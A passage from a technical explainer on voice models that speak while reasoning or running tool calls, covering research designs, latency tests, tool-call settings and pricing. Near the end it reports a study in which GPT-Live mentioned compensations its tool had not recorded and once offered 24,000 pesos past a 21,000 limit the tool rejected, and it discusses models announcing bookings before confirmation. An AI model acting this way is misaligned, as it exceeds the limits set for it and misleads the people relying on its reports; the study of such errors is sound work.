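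The researchers used about 200,000 spoken dialogues for training. DeepSeek-R1, a text model known for its reasoning, wrote the reasoning, marked the points where a preliminary conclusion was available, and wrote an update for each. Each update could be at most ten words long and use only what the reasoning had established by that point.

Speech and reasoning rarely finish together, so the system also has rules for a mismatch. If an update ends while the reasoning continues, the system finds the latest completed step that it has not yet mentioned and produces an update about it. If the reasoning finishes first, the system cancels all updates it has not started, but lets the current one finish before it gives the answer. These rules make a large difference:

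| Version, at 40 tokens a second | Silence during reasoning | Extra delay from updates that run over |
|---|---|---|
| All reasoning first, in silence | 12.82 seconds | None |
| Spoken updates without the rules | 1.03 seconds | 19.92 seconds |
| Spoken updates with the rules | 0.36 seconds | 4.34 seconds |

Accuracy on the reasoning questions in Spoken-MQA was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for the silent version. The user hears almost continuous speech instead of nearly thirteen seconds of silence, but gets the answer about four seconds later.

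Faster hardware makes this tradeoff worse. At 160 tokens a second, the reasoning that took 12.82 seconds would take about 3.2, but the extra delay was 5.66 seconds. The user would then wait longer for the model to stop talking than for it to think. A system that fast would do better with a single short acknowledgement, or none.

In a blind comparison on 50 problems, people preferred the talking version to the silent one in 85.3% of cases. The researchers have not yet compared the talking version with a system that repeats stock phrases such as "let me think", so it is unclear how much of the preference is for informative updates rather than for hearing anything at all.

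### Reasoning while the user is still talking

In all these designs, the model begins reasoning when the user stops talking. People start earlier, and a model can too. The traveller's first sentence, "I land at 14:20 and need fifty minutes to get out of the airport", is enough to work out that the traveller will be out by 15:10. A model that calculated this immediately would have less to do once the question ended.

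*SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the user's speech into four-second chunks. When a chunk ends, the model reasons about it while the user speaks the next one. Because the model is not talking, *s* is zero in the budget formula, so at 80 tokens a second it can generate up to 80 × 4 = 320 thinking tokens per chunk. If it is still reasoning when the next chunk arrives, the software cuts the reasoning off and the model continues with the new information.

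The researchers tested this on travel requests that required an average of 5.1 tool calls and took almost 19 seconds to say. A typical request asked for the cheapest flight between two cities on a certain date and then a rental car near the airport. The model can search for the flight as soon as it has the cities and the date, while the user is still asking about the car. To create training data, the researchers had a text model determine the earliest moment each call was possible.

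The model made 56.9% of the required calls correctly before the user had finished, but it completed only 35.2% of the requests, compared with 63.2% for a model that listened to the whole request first. This was mainly because it seldom retried failed calls. In the best solution, the first model makes what calls it can, the system keeps only those that succeeded, and the second model does the rest once the request is complete. This combination completed 62.3% of requests, almost as many as the second model alone, and generated only 117 tokens between the end of the request and the reply, instead of 313. The test did not count the time that outside programs take to respond, some of which early calls would also save in a real booking.

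A model that reasons while it listens can also interrupt. In another experiment, users explained their solutions to mathematics problems, and the model was supposed to interrupt when they made a mistake. It interrupted 84.8% of the wrong solutions, but also 30.6% of the correct ones. A language model rated only about 64% of the interruptions of wrong solutions as valid. So many mistaken interruptions would annoy students, and Chiang and colleagues note that developers and users should decide whether to allow interruptions at all.

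With fixed chunks, the reasoning is also always at least four seconds behind the user, and a request shorter than four seconds gains nothing. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) instead uses a measure of how complete a question is to choose when the model should start reasoning. Sometimes the question is complete before the user stops talking, and the model can ignore the rest. In other cases the user has said enough for the model to start, but it still needs the ending to answer correctly. According to *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), the model's training also favoured certain lengths of reasoning to balance accuracy against delay.

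A model can reason both before and during its reply. Chiang and colleagues, whose team developed both SHANKS and STITCH, suggest combining the two methods. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) observes that models like SHANKS stop reasoning explicitly when they begin to reply, and presents a model with separate channels for listening, writing and speaking. The writing channel stays active throughout, and the user can read it.

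### Speaking before the reasoning is finished

Any model that speaks while reasoning risks saying something that its later reasoning contradicts. It can then only add a correction, whereas a model that reasons silently first can fix the mistake before the user hears it.

In Wu and colleagues' tests on arithmetic with long numbers, the model that spoke at once was almost 17 points less accurate than the one that reasoned first. A bare sum, unlike a word problem, leaves the model nothing to restate while it thinks, so it may have to commit to a number before calculating it. Waiting for 80 thinking tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy and took less than a second, which makes the delay worthwhile for arithmetic.

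The model can also correct itself aloud. *Thinking While Speaking* cites research showing that repeated corrections reduce users' trust and confidence, especially in speech. Its Talker avoids this problem by leaving the facts to the Reasoner. InterRS has no such division, and its researchers had to guard against unexplained reversals. Under their scoring guide, a reply gets zero for fluency if it first gives a total loss of 48 units and later a net loss of 32.

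Progress reports can also be wrong, even when the model saves its answer for the end. In an example from the Meta paper, a boat takes on water while its owner rows to a shore "64 seconds away". The model wrongly assumes that "seconds" is a slip for "feet" and says so aloud. The user corrects the mistake, which silent reasoning would have hidden, and the model reaches the right answer. The paper presents this exchange only as a possible future use, because the system cannot yet handle interruptions.

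If the user had not spoken up, the mistake might have become harder to undo. Before the system composes its final answer, it adds everything it has said to the reasoning so that the answer agrees with its earlier speech. This makes the conversation smoother, but it could also lead the model to keep an earlier error. The researchers did not test for this.

A safer policy is to say only what will be true whatever the reasoning concludes. *SayWhen* (Huang, Su et al., 2026) develops this policy for speech that starts before the user has finished. For example, a customer who says "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether" might want to track, return, exchange or cancel the order. The agent has to look up the order in every case, so it can already say "I'll pull up the order". The system generates four likely continuations, plans a response to each and looks for a first step that all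 four plans share. It then briefly holds back the sentence announcing that step, and cancels it if the customer changes the request during the delay.

In a test with 72 unfinished requests, a system that relied on the single most likely continuation spoke early without a conflict in 8.2% of cases, but in other cases it said things that turned out not to fit. Requiring all four plans to agree eliminated the conflicts but lowered the share to 6.0%. Both shares were low largely because planning took about 1.6 seconds, which was often too long to allow early speech. Fixed rules for common shop requests were much faster and raised the share to 31.7%, still without conflicts.

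Huang and colleagues then tried the rules in 30 simulated shop conversations. The agent spoke early in 22 of them, on average 1.5 seconds before the customer finished. In 21 of those 22, nothing it said early conflicted with the request. It completed 16 of the 30 tasks, the same number as an agent that always waited.

### Which designs fit Google's models

Judging from Google's documentation, Extended Thinking can apparently keep reasoning after its turn ends and speak again later, so it seems to best fit the designs with separate streams for thinking and talking. In STITCH and Mini-Omni-Reasoner, reasoning advances only in step with the speech, and STITCH's training examples always finish the reasoning before the reply ends. Neither could say "Sure, let me build that" and then work silently for several seconds unless its developers changed the format to allow silence.

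Among the two-stream designs, Meta's is the most similar to Gemini's, since it also acknowledges the request, reports progress and saves the answer for last. Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner paper shows that people at the company were working on separating talking from reasoning two years before the launch. The paper is weak evidence about the product, because its system handled text and many other groups have adopted the same division.

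Google calls Gemini 3.8 Live's reasoning "interleaved", which suggests that it works more like STITCH or Mini-Omni-Reasoner. If the model does a fixed amount of thinking for each stretch of speech, that could also explain why developers cannot set its thinking level. But STITCH's experiments with shorter chunks show that the amount of thinking in an interleaved model can be adjusted, so Google may have left the setting out for other reasons.

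Google's documentation doesn't indicate that either model starts to reason before the user has finished, though nothing rules it out. *The Silent Thought* (2026) explores latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal numerical state without writing thinking tokens. Gemini is less likely to work this way, because developers can request written summaries of its thinking, which suggests that at least part of it is text.

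Answer speed might help distinguish the designs. In STITCH's format, ten seconds of speech take five chunks of 39 tokens, and generating those 195 tokens at 80 a second would delay the answer by about 2.4 seconds. Two networks on separate hardware would avoid this delay. A developer could give Extended Thinking the same hard request many times, telling it in half of the trials to stay silent until it has the answer. If the silent trials were consistently faster, speech and reasoning would probably be sharing the same computing capacity. The developer would also have to rule out the delay that Meta's researchers found, in which the model completes its sentence before giving an answer it has already reached.

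## Tool calls that run while the conversation continues

A flight search may take ten seconds no matter how fast the model reasons. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live left the user waiting in silence during the search, but both 3.8 models can keep talking while it runs.

### Synchronous and asynchronous calls

A tool call contains the name of a tool and the details to pass to it, such as a city and a date. The developer's application runs the tool and sends back the result.

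Gemini 3.1 Flash Live supports only synchronous tool calls, which pause the conversation until the result arrives. According to Google's *Tool use with Live API*, users cannot interact with the model during this pause, so someone who thinks of a second question has to wait to ask it.

In an asynchronous tool call, the model sends the same request, but the conversation continues while the tool runs. Google offered this feature in Gemini 2.5 Flash Live, dropped it in 3.1 and brought it back in the 3.8 models. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, lists the removal in 3.1 as a breaking change for developers who moved from 2.5.

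Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether tool calls are asynchronous by default. Its comparison of the Live models lists asynchronous calls as the default for Gemini 3.8 Live, but according to its tools guide, calls run in sequence unless the developer changes a setting. The guide's Thai edition, *การใช้เครื่องมือกับ Live API*, repeats this beside sample code for Gemini 3.8 Live. The comparison is probably right because it covers each model separately, but developers can set each tool's behaviour explicitly instead of relying on the default. In Google's example, the tool that turns the lights on runs in the background, and the tool that turns them off pauses the conversation. LiveKit's software has one setting for all the tools in a session.

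### The exchange, message by message

Google Cloud provides sample code for an agent with two tools, a flight search that can take up to ten seconds and a weather lookup that is almost instant. Suppose a user asks this agent for a flight and then wonders about the weather. The application and Google's server exchange these messages:

1. The application opens a connection and sends a message that configures the session. It declares each tool by name, with a description of what the tool does and the details it needs.
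2. The user asks for a flight. The model generates a tool call, and the server sends it to the application with an identifier for that particular call.
3. The application hands the search to a background worker and goes on receiving messages.
4. The user asks about the weather in London. The model makes a second call, with its own identifier, and answers when the result comes back.
5. The flight search finishes. The application sends the result with the identifier from step 2. In the sample code, it contains an Air Canada flight for $350 and a WestJet flight for $290.
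6. The model works the result into the conversation, for instance by telling the user about the two fares.

The weather result arrives first although the user asked for it second. The identifiers are there to match each result to its call.

A programmer can easily lose the benefit in step 3. Google Cloud warns that the application freezes the connection if it waits for the search inside the loop that receives messages. The model may be ready to talk about the weather, but the user won't hear it until the search ends.

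### When the model speaks the result

The user may be in the middle of another question by step 5, so Google lets the application attach one of three settings to a result. Google Cloud illustrates the settings with variations on its ticket-booking conversation, in which the user asks for the time in New York. In the first two cases in the table, the booking goes through before the model gives the time.

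| Setting | What the model does with the result | What the user hears |
|---|---|---|
| INTERRUPT | Speaks it at once | The flight is booked. The question about the time gets no answer |
| WHEN_IDLE | Waits for the current exchange to end | The time, then the news about the flight |
| SILENT | Keeps it for later | The time. The user learns about the flight only by asking |

Google Cloud recommends INTERRUPT only for critical alerts. SILENT is not fully reliable, because the model sometimes talks about the tool anyway. Developers can instruct the model to say nothing when it uses that tool, or they can withhold the result from the model. Withholding the result guarantees that the model won't announce it, but also means the model won't know it if the user asks.

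Only one of the 3.8 models accepts these settings, according to Google:

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous calls | The only kind | Optional | Not supported |
| Asynchronous calls | Not supported | Default | The only kind |
| Choice of when to speak a result | No | Yes | No |

Google does not explain why Extended Thinking lacks the choice. Tool results may go first to the background reasoning, which may need to make more calls before the model has anything to tell the user. If so, an instruction to speak a result immediately would make little sense.

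Developers can work around some of this. An application can hold a result back until the user stops talking, but the model then starts reasoning about it later. For an urgent alert, the application can interrupt the model with a text message marked as a complete turn.

Even with Gemini 3.8 Live, the setting is easy to misplace, because Google's tools guide puts it inside the tool result and Google Cloud's documentation puts it beside the result. If the setting is missing, the Live API uses what Google Cloud calls its "original method", which the documentation doesn't describe. A developer who puts the setting in the wrong place might therefore get no error message, and the model might speak at the wrong moment.

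### A second call that depends on the first

Suppose the user says: "Find me a flight to Vancouver tomorrow, and book the cheapest one that gets me to my three o'clock meeting." Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned that the office is an hour from the airport. The search returns the two fares from Google Cloud's sample, with arrival times added here for illustration:

| Flight | Price | Lands | User reaches the office |
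|---|---|---|---|
| WestJet | $290 | 14:30 | 15:30 |
| Air Canada | $350 | 12:15 | 13:15 |

The second call has to tell the booking tool which flight to book, so it cannot start until the first has returned. The model then has to combine the arrival times with the earlier remark about the office, reject the cheaper flight and put the other one in its second call. An application that automatically booked the cheapest result would buy the WestJet ticket, and the user would arrive half an hour late. If both flights landed too late, the model should ask the user what to do instead of booking anything.

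Running the calls in the background does not shorten this chain. The total is

search time + reasoning time + booking time.

A ten-second search, two seconds of thinking (200 tokens at 100 tokens a second) and a four-second booking take 16 seconds when run one after another. But the flight search and the weather lookup can overlap because neither needs the other's result.

The model can do some of this work in code. According to Google's tools guide, a Live model can answer one prompt with several calls and code that chains their outputs. A few lines would be enough to apply a rule such as "the cheapest flight that lands by two o'clock", but the model would still have to work out from the conversation that two o'clock is the limit.

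Synchronous calls also keep dependent calls in order, because the model cannot continue until it has the result. If a flight search runs asynchronously, the model could try to book a flight before the search finishes, using a guessed flight number. An application can protect against this by refusing any flight number that the search did not return. With Gemini 3.8 Live, the developer can also make the search synchronous.

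Google's *Live API best practices* recommends stating in each tool's description when the model should use it. Its example is a career coach who arranges appointments. The model first checks whether the client already has an appointment. It fetches the available times only if there is none, and books one only after the client explicitly confirms the date and time. These conditions reduce the reasoning the model has to do, because the developer has already worked out the order.

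The same rule would suit the flight booking. The model would say that the WestJet flight is cheaper but lands too late, offer the Air Canada flight for $350, and book it only if the user agrees. Google also says the model performs best on tasks with single calls. That advice predates the 3.8 models, so they may handle multiple calls better than it implies.

### The user changes the request

If the user says, "Actually, make it Thursday," while the application is booking a Wednesday flight, what happens next depends on whether the model is speaking.

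If the user speaks while the model is responding, the remark interrupts the response, and the server drops the pending call and sends its identifier to the application. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, specifies that the application does not need to return a result for a cancelled call. However, if the call was to book a flight, the server's message does not stop the airline's system, which may already have issued the ticket. pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, a reference page for Dart programmers, suggests that applications may try to undo any side effects. This requires a record of what the application did for each identifier and a way to reverse it. Some purchases cannot be reversed, which is another reason to ask the user for confirmation first.

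According to pub.dev, the server sends a cancellation only when the user interrupts the model's turn. If the model is silent, the application would therefore go on booking the Wednesday flight. The model would have to detect that the new request conflicts with the old one and cancel the booking through another call, which it can do only if the developer has given it a tool for cancelling.

The cancellation rule can also stop a call that the user still wants. Google Cloud, however, describes tool execution as "completely independent of chat turns". Both statements could be true if interruptions cancel pending calls but ordinary new turns don't. Developers can check by starting a slow call, talking over the model and watching for a cancellation message.

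### Late and repeated results

While a slow tool runs, users who hear nothing tend to say "hello?" or "are you there?", and Google Cloud warns that this can lead the model to make the same call again. This is one reason it recommends having the model ask the user to wait. It also tells developers that their application can ignore a repeated call while the first is pending, if the use case allows it. A weather service could always do this, but a ticket agent needs more care because a second identical call might be a mistake or a request for another seat.

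The user may have moved on by the time a result arrives. WHEN_IDLE prevents the result from interrupting a new topic, and SILENT suits a result the user may no longer need. With Extended Thinking, the application itself has to check that a late result still matters before sending it. The application can also set a time limit and return an error when a tool takes too long, so the model has something to tell the user.

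*Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a thread on LiveKit's forum, explains that Gemini 2.5 Live may speak again when an asynchronous tool finishes. One suggested remedy was to switch to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which waits for the result and then speaks once. Developers using Gemini 3.8 Live could make the call synchronous or mark the result SILENT. Extended Thinking offers neither option, so developers using it would have to rely on written instructions.

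### Conflicting results

Google's guides to tool calls give no rule for results that contradict each other. If a user asks for Wednesday flights and then switches to Thursday, the Wednesday search may finish last. A model that treats the newest result as the current one would then offer a flight on the wrong day. The application can prevent this by withholding the Wednesday result, or by including the travel date in each result so the model can compare it with the latest request.

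In other cases, the newest result is correct but changes the decision. The search might list a seat at $290, and the booking program might then return a price of $340. The user agreed only to the lower price, so the model should confirm the new one with the user before booking. A developer can enforce this by having the application send the agreed price to the booking program as an upper limit.

### Announcing success too early

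With asynchronous calls, the model can speak while a booking is still in progress, so it could tell the user the flight is booked before the airline has confirmed it. Synchronous calls make this mistake much less likely. Google Cloud's scripted "please wait" sentence also avoids it, because the sentence is true whether or not the booking succeeds.

Developers can also cause the mistake. The sample program in Google's tools guide answers every call with a fixed result, "ok", which is good enough for a demonstration with a light switch. If a travel application sent "ok" as soon as it started a booking, the model could reasonably conclude that the user had a ticket. The application should wait for the booking program to finish, then send a result that states whether the booking succeeded.

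Google recommends written instructions with specific examples for behaviour that the model must avoid, and suggests adding the word "unmistakably" if the model is still not precise enough. A developer could instruct the model not to say a ticket is booked until the booking tool has returned a confirmation. With Gemini 3.8 Live, making the booking call synchronous is a stronger safeguard. Extended Thinking does not allow synchronous calls, so it is safer for the application to take the booking status directly from the booking program and show it on the screen.

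## How long the user waits

The user waits for three things: the first sound, the first informative words and the end of the answer. Informative words tell the user something new about the answer, so repeating a traveller's own arrival time ("So, you land at 14:20") doesn't count. If a voice model says "let me check that" within a second, a single latency figure makes it look fast, even if the answer takes another ten seconds.

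Companies that build voice agents already separate some of these waits. LiveKit's *Benchmarks* page lists the time to the first token, the first complete sentence and the end of the response. A model that opens with a short fragment can produce its first token long before its first complete sentence.

### The three waits in one request

If, as before, 0.8 seconds of silence are followed by 500 thinking tokens at 100 a second, the model finishes reasoning 5.8 seconds after the traveller stops asking about the four o'clock meeting. The answer, "No, you'd get there at quarter past four", then takes 2.5 seconds to say. After its first 200 thinking tokens, the model has calculated that the traveller will leave the airport at 15:10. These timings are illustrative and leave out network delay.

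| What the user hears during the reasoning | First sound | First informative words | End of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 s | 5.8 s | 8.3 s |
| "Let me check" | 1.0 s | 5.8 s | 8.3 s |
| "Let me check", then "You'll be out of the airport by ten past three" | 1.0 s | 2.8 s | 8.3 s |

The acknowledgement ends the silence 4.8 seconds sooner but contains no information about the meeting. The progress report gives the traveller a useful fact three seconds before the answer. Neither changes when the answer ends.

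A progress report delays the answer if it runs past the end of the reasoning, as some did in Meta's system. The report in the table takes three seconds to say and ends just in time to avoid a delay.

Reasoning while speaking can make long answers finish sooner. Suppose an itinerary takes five seconds to work out and 15 seconds to read aloud. A model that finishes reasoning before it speaks will be done after 0.8 + 5 + 15 = 20.8 seconds. If one second of reasoning is enough for the first part of the trip, the model can work out the rest while it talks and be done after 0.8 + 1 + 15 = 16.8 seconds. This wouldn't save time on the traveller's question, because the answer begins with "No" and the model has to work that out before it speaks.

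### Measured delays for Google's models

Independent testers have published figures for only one of the three waits in the 3.8 models, the wait for the first sound. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

| Model | Time to first audio | Big Bench Audio, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 0.96 s | 71.3% |
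| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 2.99 s | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 1.35 s | 97.7% |

The accuracy scores for Gemini 3.1 are slightly higher than those from March, possibly because Artificial Analysis changed its grading in May. Artificial Analysis lists Extended Thinking only at the high thinking level, so the delay at the low and medium levels is unknown.

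Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines time to first audio as the average number of seconds a model takes to generate its first token of audio on the Big Bench Audio questions. The 1,000 questions are spoken by 23 synthetic voices. In equal numbers, they ask whether an argument is valid, whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, how many items of some kind a list contains, and whether someone is telling the truth. In one of the questions about steps, a person takes ten steps, turns around, takes four steps and then six, and turns around again. The answer is just "yes", but the model has to track the person's position to get it.

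The methodology does not specify when timing starts. The leaderboard lists 0.63 seconds for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog, which is less than the 0.8 seconds of silence that the Live API waits for by default. The timing therefore probably excludes at least part of that wait, so a user might hear the first sound later than the listed time.

The methodology also doesn't specify whether an acknowledgement counts as a reply. Taken literally, the definition covers any audio, so "let me check" would end the measured wait. Extended Thinking's 1.35 seconds could be the time to an acknowledgement, the time to an answer or an average of both, depending on how often the model acknowledges these questions before answering.

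Results for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which can also open with "let me check that" while it reasons, suggest that this matters. Artificial Analysis gives its time to first audio as 1.12 seconds at minimal effort and 1.14 at high effort, but it answers 71.8% of the questions correctly at minimal effort and 96.6% at high effort. The extra reasoning must take some time, so much of it probably happens after the first sound. An earlier news item, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, gave the time to first audio at high effort as 2.33 seconds.

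A second test supports the figure for Gemini 3.8 Live. *IndicFDB* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents in Indian languages, found that the model took 1.125 to 1.4 seconds to respond, depending on which of ten languages was used. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 1.747 to 2.197 seconds in nine languages. Gemini 3.8 Live also stayed quiet in every test where the speaker only paused, so it did not respond faster by cutting people off. The benchmark did not include Extended Thinking.

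### A test that timed sound and content separately

The best evidence on the gap between first sound and first content comes from OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can also talk while a tool runs. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two cascades on freight price negotiations. A program played the same recorded lines to all three systems, in 77 calls per system. It measured the time from the end of each line to the first sound of any kind and to the first speech with content. The faster cascade ran on Pipecat, an open-source framework.

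| Median wait | First sound | Content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 2.13 s | 2.44 s |
| Pipecat cascade | 2.60 s | 2.62 s |

GPT-Live started speaking almost half a second sooner, partly because a quarter of its responses began with a short filler such as "mm" or "let me check". It reached content only 0.17 seconds sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. That figure may overstate its lead, because the program counted most stretches of speech longer than 0.6 seconds as content and could have included some longer fillers. When the researchers counted responses only after the price or compensation tool had returned a result, the lead shrank to 0.08 seconds.

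The study also shows that the measured delay can depend heavily on where the tester measures it. OpenAI advertises a delay of about 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, and the model's own timestamps matched that figure. But the caller waited three times as long, mainly because the audio spent about 1.4 more seconds in the network and OpenAI's service. The test did not include a telephone network, which would have added more delay. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for Gemini, so its delay on a real call could also be well above the leaderboard figure.

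Tool calls added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in all three systems, which is more than the difference between any two of them. For a booking agent, a faster tool may therefore save the caller more time than a faster voice model.

### How people judge delays and fillers

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine animated characters in virtual reality. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. While the user waited, a character did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, one moment".

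After each conversation, participants rated whether the character had been quick to start responding "meaningfully". The gesture and filler contained no part of the answer, so they could not change the true delay. They still improved the ratings at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, whereas the loading icon made no significant difference. The filler did not help significantly at 1.5 seconds.

But the filler had a much smaller effect than the delay. For this rating, partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.42 for the delay and 0.08 for the type of filler. Fillers did not significantly improve engagement, the character's perceived competence or people's willingness to talk to it again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose as their favourite a character that had replied in 1.5 seconds, and 11 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds.

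Most participants still wanted some sign of activity. For future applications, 35 preferred the gesture and filler, 12 the loading icon and seven no signal. Participants were also more willing to use the slowest characters if these had fillers.

Fillers can annoy people when they don't fit the conversation. In *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), 18 people talked to a virtual character that took about two seconds to reply. In one condition, the character spoke a filler picked at random from 24 recordings, such as "Hmm" or "Let me see". In another, it tapped its fingers or folded its arms and looked around. On a five-point scale of distraction, the spoken fillers scored 2.78 and the gestures 1.89. Participants rated the character as no more lifelike with fillers than when it waited in silence, and some found the fillers jittery or unnatural. The researchers recommend leaving fillers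 out if they can't suit the context.

These results might not carry over to a phone call, where the user can't see a gesture or tell from silence whether anyone is still there. Maslych and colleagues' experiment also combined the spoken filler with a gesture, so it can't show how well the filler would work alone. Sixteen participants found the gestures more helpful, 14 found the filler more helpful, and 24 rated them equally.

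The wording of a filler also seems to matter. According to research that Maslych and colleagues review, simple fillers such as "uh" can make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, while "let me think" with a matching gesture does not. *Wait for It* also describes an earlier study of 360 people, by Boukaram and colleagues, in which an agent seemed faster, but not necessarily more likeable, when it used fillers that fitted the context than when it showed a loading icon. Extended Thinking can refer to the user's request in its acknowledgements and progress reports, so it could avoid some of the problems of random fillers, though nobody has yet tested this with users.

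A model can mislead the user if it goes beyond fillers like "one moment" and makes claims about the answer while it waits. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, GPT-Live was supposed to call a tool before it offered the carrier any non-monetary compensation. In 61 of its 77 calls, it mentioned at least one compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the cascades. It once offered 24,000 pesos, although the limit was 21,000 and the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. These differences suggest that a model that can talk before a tool returns is more likely to make such errors, though the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

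### Does talking while reasoning remove the trade-off?

Google argues that a voice model can now be both fast and intelligent. On its *Live dialogue* page, Google DeepMind promises "deep reasoning" on complex requests "without stalling the conversation". Artificial Analysis' figures support this for the wait before the first sound. Raising Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from minimal to high thinking delayed the first sound by 2.03 seconds. Using Extended Thinking instead of Gemini 3.8 Live delays it by only 0.17 seconds and raises accuracy by six points.

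Some of that improvement does not come from talking while reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Live's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1's was at its minimal level, and it starts only 0.22 seconds later. A better model may need fewer thinking tokens, and faster hardware can generate them sooner. Both would shorten the wait even for a model that reasons silently.

The main objection is that Google has hidden the delay instead of removing it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high level was silent for 2.99 seconds, but the first sound may well have been the start of its answer. If Extended Thinking says "let me check" after 1.35 seconds and takes another two seconds to start its answer, the answer starts after 3.35 seconds, later than before. The leaderboard would still show Extended Thinking as more than twice as fast. Only measuring the time to the answer could settle this, and neither Google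 nor Artificial Analysis has published that measurement.

Defenders of the design can reply that a user who knows what the model is doing can use the time to correct it. Suppose a flight search with reasoning takes 12 seconds, and the model has misheard "Thursday" as "Wednesday". With a silent model, the user discovers the mistake at second 12, spends two seconds correcting it and gets the right flights at second 26. If the model says "I'm looking at Wednesday flights" and the user corrects it by second 7, the right flights arrive at second 19, which shortens the real wait by seven seconds.

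This reply applies to informative progress reports but not to acknowledgements. "Let me check that" gives the user nothing to correct, although it signals that the model has heard the request and the line is still open. Interrupting also saves time only if the model then stops the Wednesday search, and if the report accurately describes what the model is doing. None of these studies measured how often users redirect a voice model while it reasons, or how much time that saves them.

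The trade-off between more reasoning and a shorter wait has largely disappeared for the first sound, and may have become smaller for informative words. It remains for the full answer to a short, hard question, because more reasoning still takes more time. Which wait matters most depends on the user's situation. A driver who asks for a restaurant may be happy to hear two updates before the recommendation, while a support agent with a customer on another line needs the answer itself.

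Live comparisons suggest that many people don't value the extra reasoning in everyday conversations. In Artificial Analysis' Speech Agent Arena, participants carry out the same task with two hidden models and choose the one they prefer. Gemini 3.8 Live has a rating of 1063 and Extended Thinking 927. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the expected share of people who would prefer Gemini 3.8 Live is

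1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−136 ÷ 400)) ≈ 69%.

The reason isn't clear from the ratings, and the voice or the wording could matter as much as the delay. The tasks also favour a quick model, because 20 of the 35 need no tools and a typical one, asking about a swimming pool's Sunday hours and family ticket prices, takes little reasoning.

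## How it differs from Gemini 3.8 Live in settings, price and availability

Gemini 3.8 Live and Extended Thinking use the same interface and accept the same kinds of input. They differ mainly in how they reason, how they handle tool calls and how many tokens they are likely to generate. Participants in the Speech Agent Arena tended to prefer Gemini 3.8 Live for simple tasks, so Extended Thinking isn't always the better choice.

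| | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recommended use | Most voice agents that need quick replies | Requests that need more background reasoning |
| Input | Audio, text, and images at up to one per second | Same |
| Output | Audio, with an optional transcript | Same |
| Token limits | Probably 131,072 in, 65,536 out | Same |
| Thinking | Interleaved, with no level to set | Background, at low, medium or high |
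| Language | Model chooses automatically | Same |
| Missing features | Thinking level | Minimal thinking, synchronous tool calls, choice of when to speak a tool result |
| Status | Generally available since 15 September 2026 | Same |
| Google products | Search Live | Gemini Live, Docs, Gmail and Keep |

The token limits in the table are inferred from the models released before and after this pair. The figures come from Google's page for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a directory entry based on Google's model card, gives 128,000 and 64,000 for the newer model, which are probably the same limits rounded. At 25 tokens per second of audio, 131,072 tokens cover about 87 minutes, so an ordinary phone call will not come near the limits.

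General availability is Google's label for stable, production-ready versions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was only released as a preview, and Google now calls it a legacy model and recommends moving to Gemini 3.8 Live. Extended Thinking is therefore an option for particular needs, not the standard upgrade. In its release notes, Google promises dialogue "without reasoning delays" only for Gemini 3.8 Live. For Extended Thinking, it promises high reasoning and doesn't mention delay.

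### Switching between the models

Switching between the two models requires changing more than the model's name in a program. A developer moving from Gemini 3.8 Live to Extended Thinking must remove any settings for synchronous tool calls and for the timing of results, and the program must check *interaction_status* before treating the session as idle. A developer moving the other way must remove the thinking level, because Gemini 3.8 Live does not accept one.

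Google's sample code for Extended Thinking sets the thinking level to low. That is a reasonable starting point for a phone agent, but Artificial Analysis lists results only for the high level, so developers have to test how much accuracy they lose at the low level.

Neither model lets the developer set a language code. A company that wants replies only in Spanish has to ask for this in its written instructions. Both models can use any of the voices from Google's speech synthesis models, so an application can keep the same named voice when it switches between the two models.

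### Where the price difference comes from

Google charges for its Live models by the token, with different rates for text, sound and pictures. In March 2026, Google's price list gave these rates for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live:

| | Per million tokens | Per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Text input | $0.75 | |
| Audio input | $3.00 | $0.005 |
| Image and video input | $1.00 | $0.002 |
| Text output | $4.50 | |
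| Audio output | $12.00 | $0.018 |

The audio prices per minute follow from the number of tokens. Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio for its translation model Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which makes 1,500 a minute. At the rate for audio output, a minute then costs

1,500 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.018,

which matches the list. The same sum for audio input gives $0.0045, which Google rounds to $0.005.

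One press report on the September launch gives the same two audio prices, $0.005 and $0.018 a minute, but does not distinguish between the two new models. Gemini 3.8 Live therefore seems to cost the same as its predecessor. This is less certain for Extended Thinking, and a higher rate would raise all the costs below in proportion.

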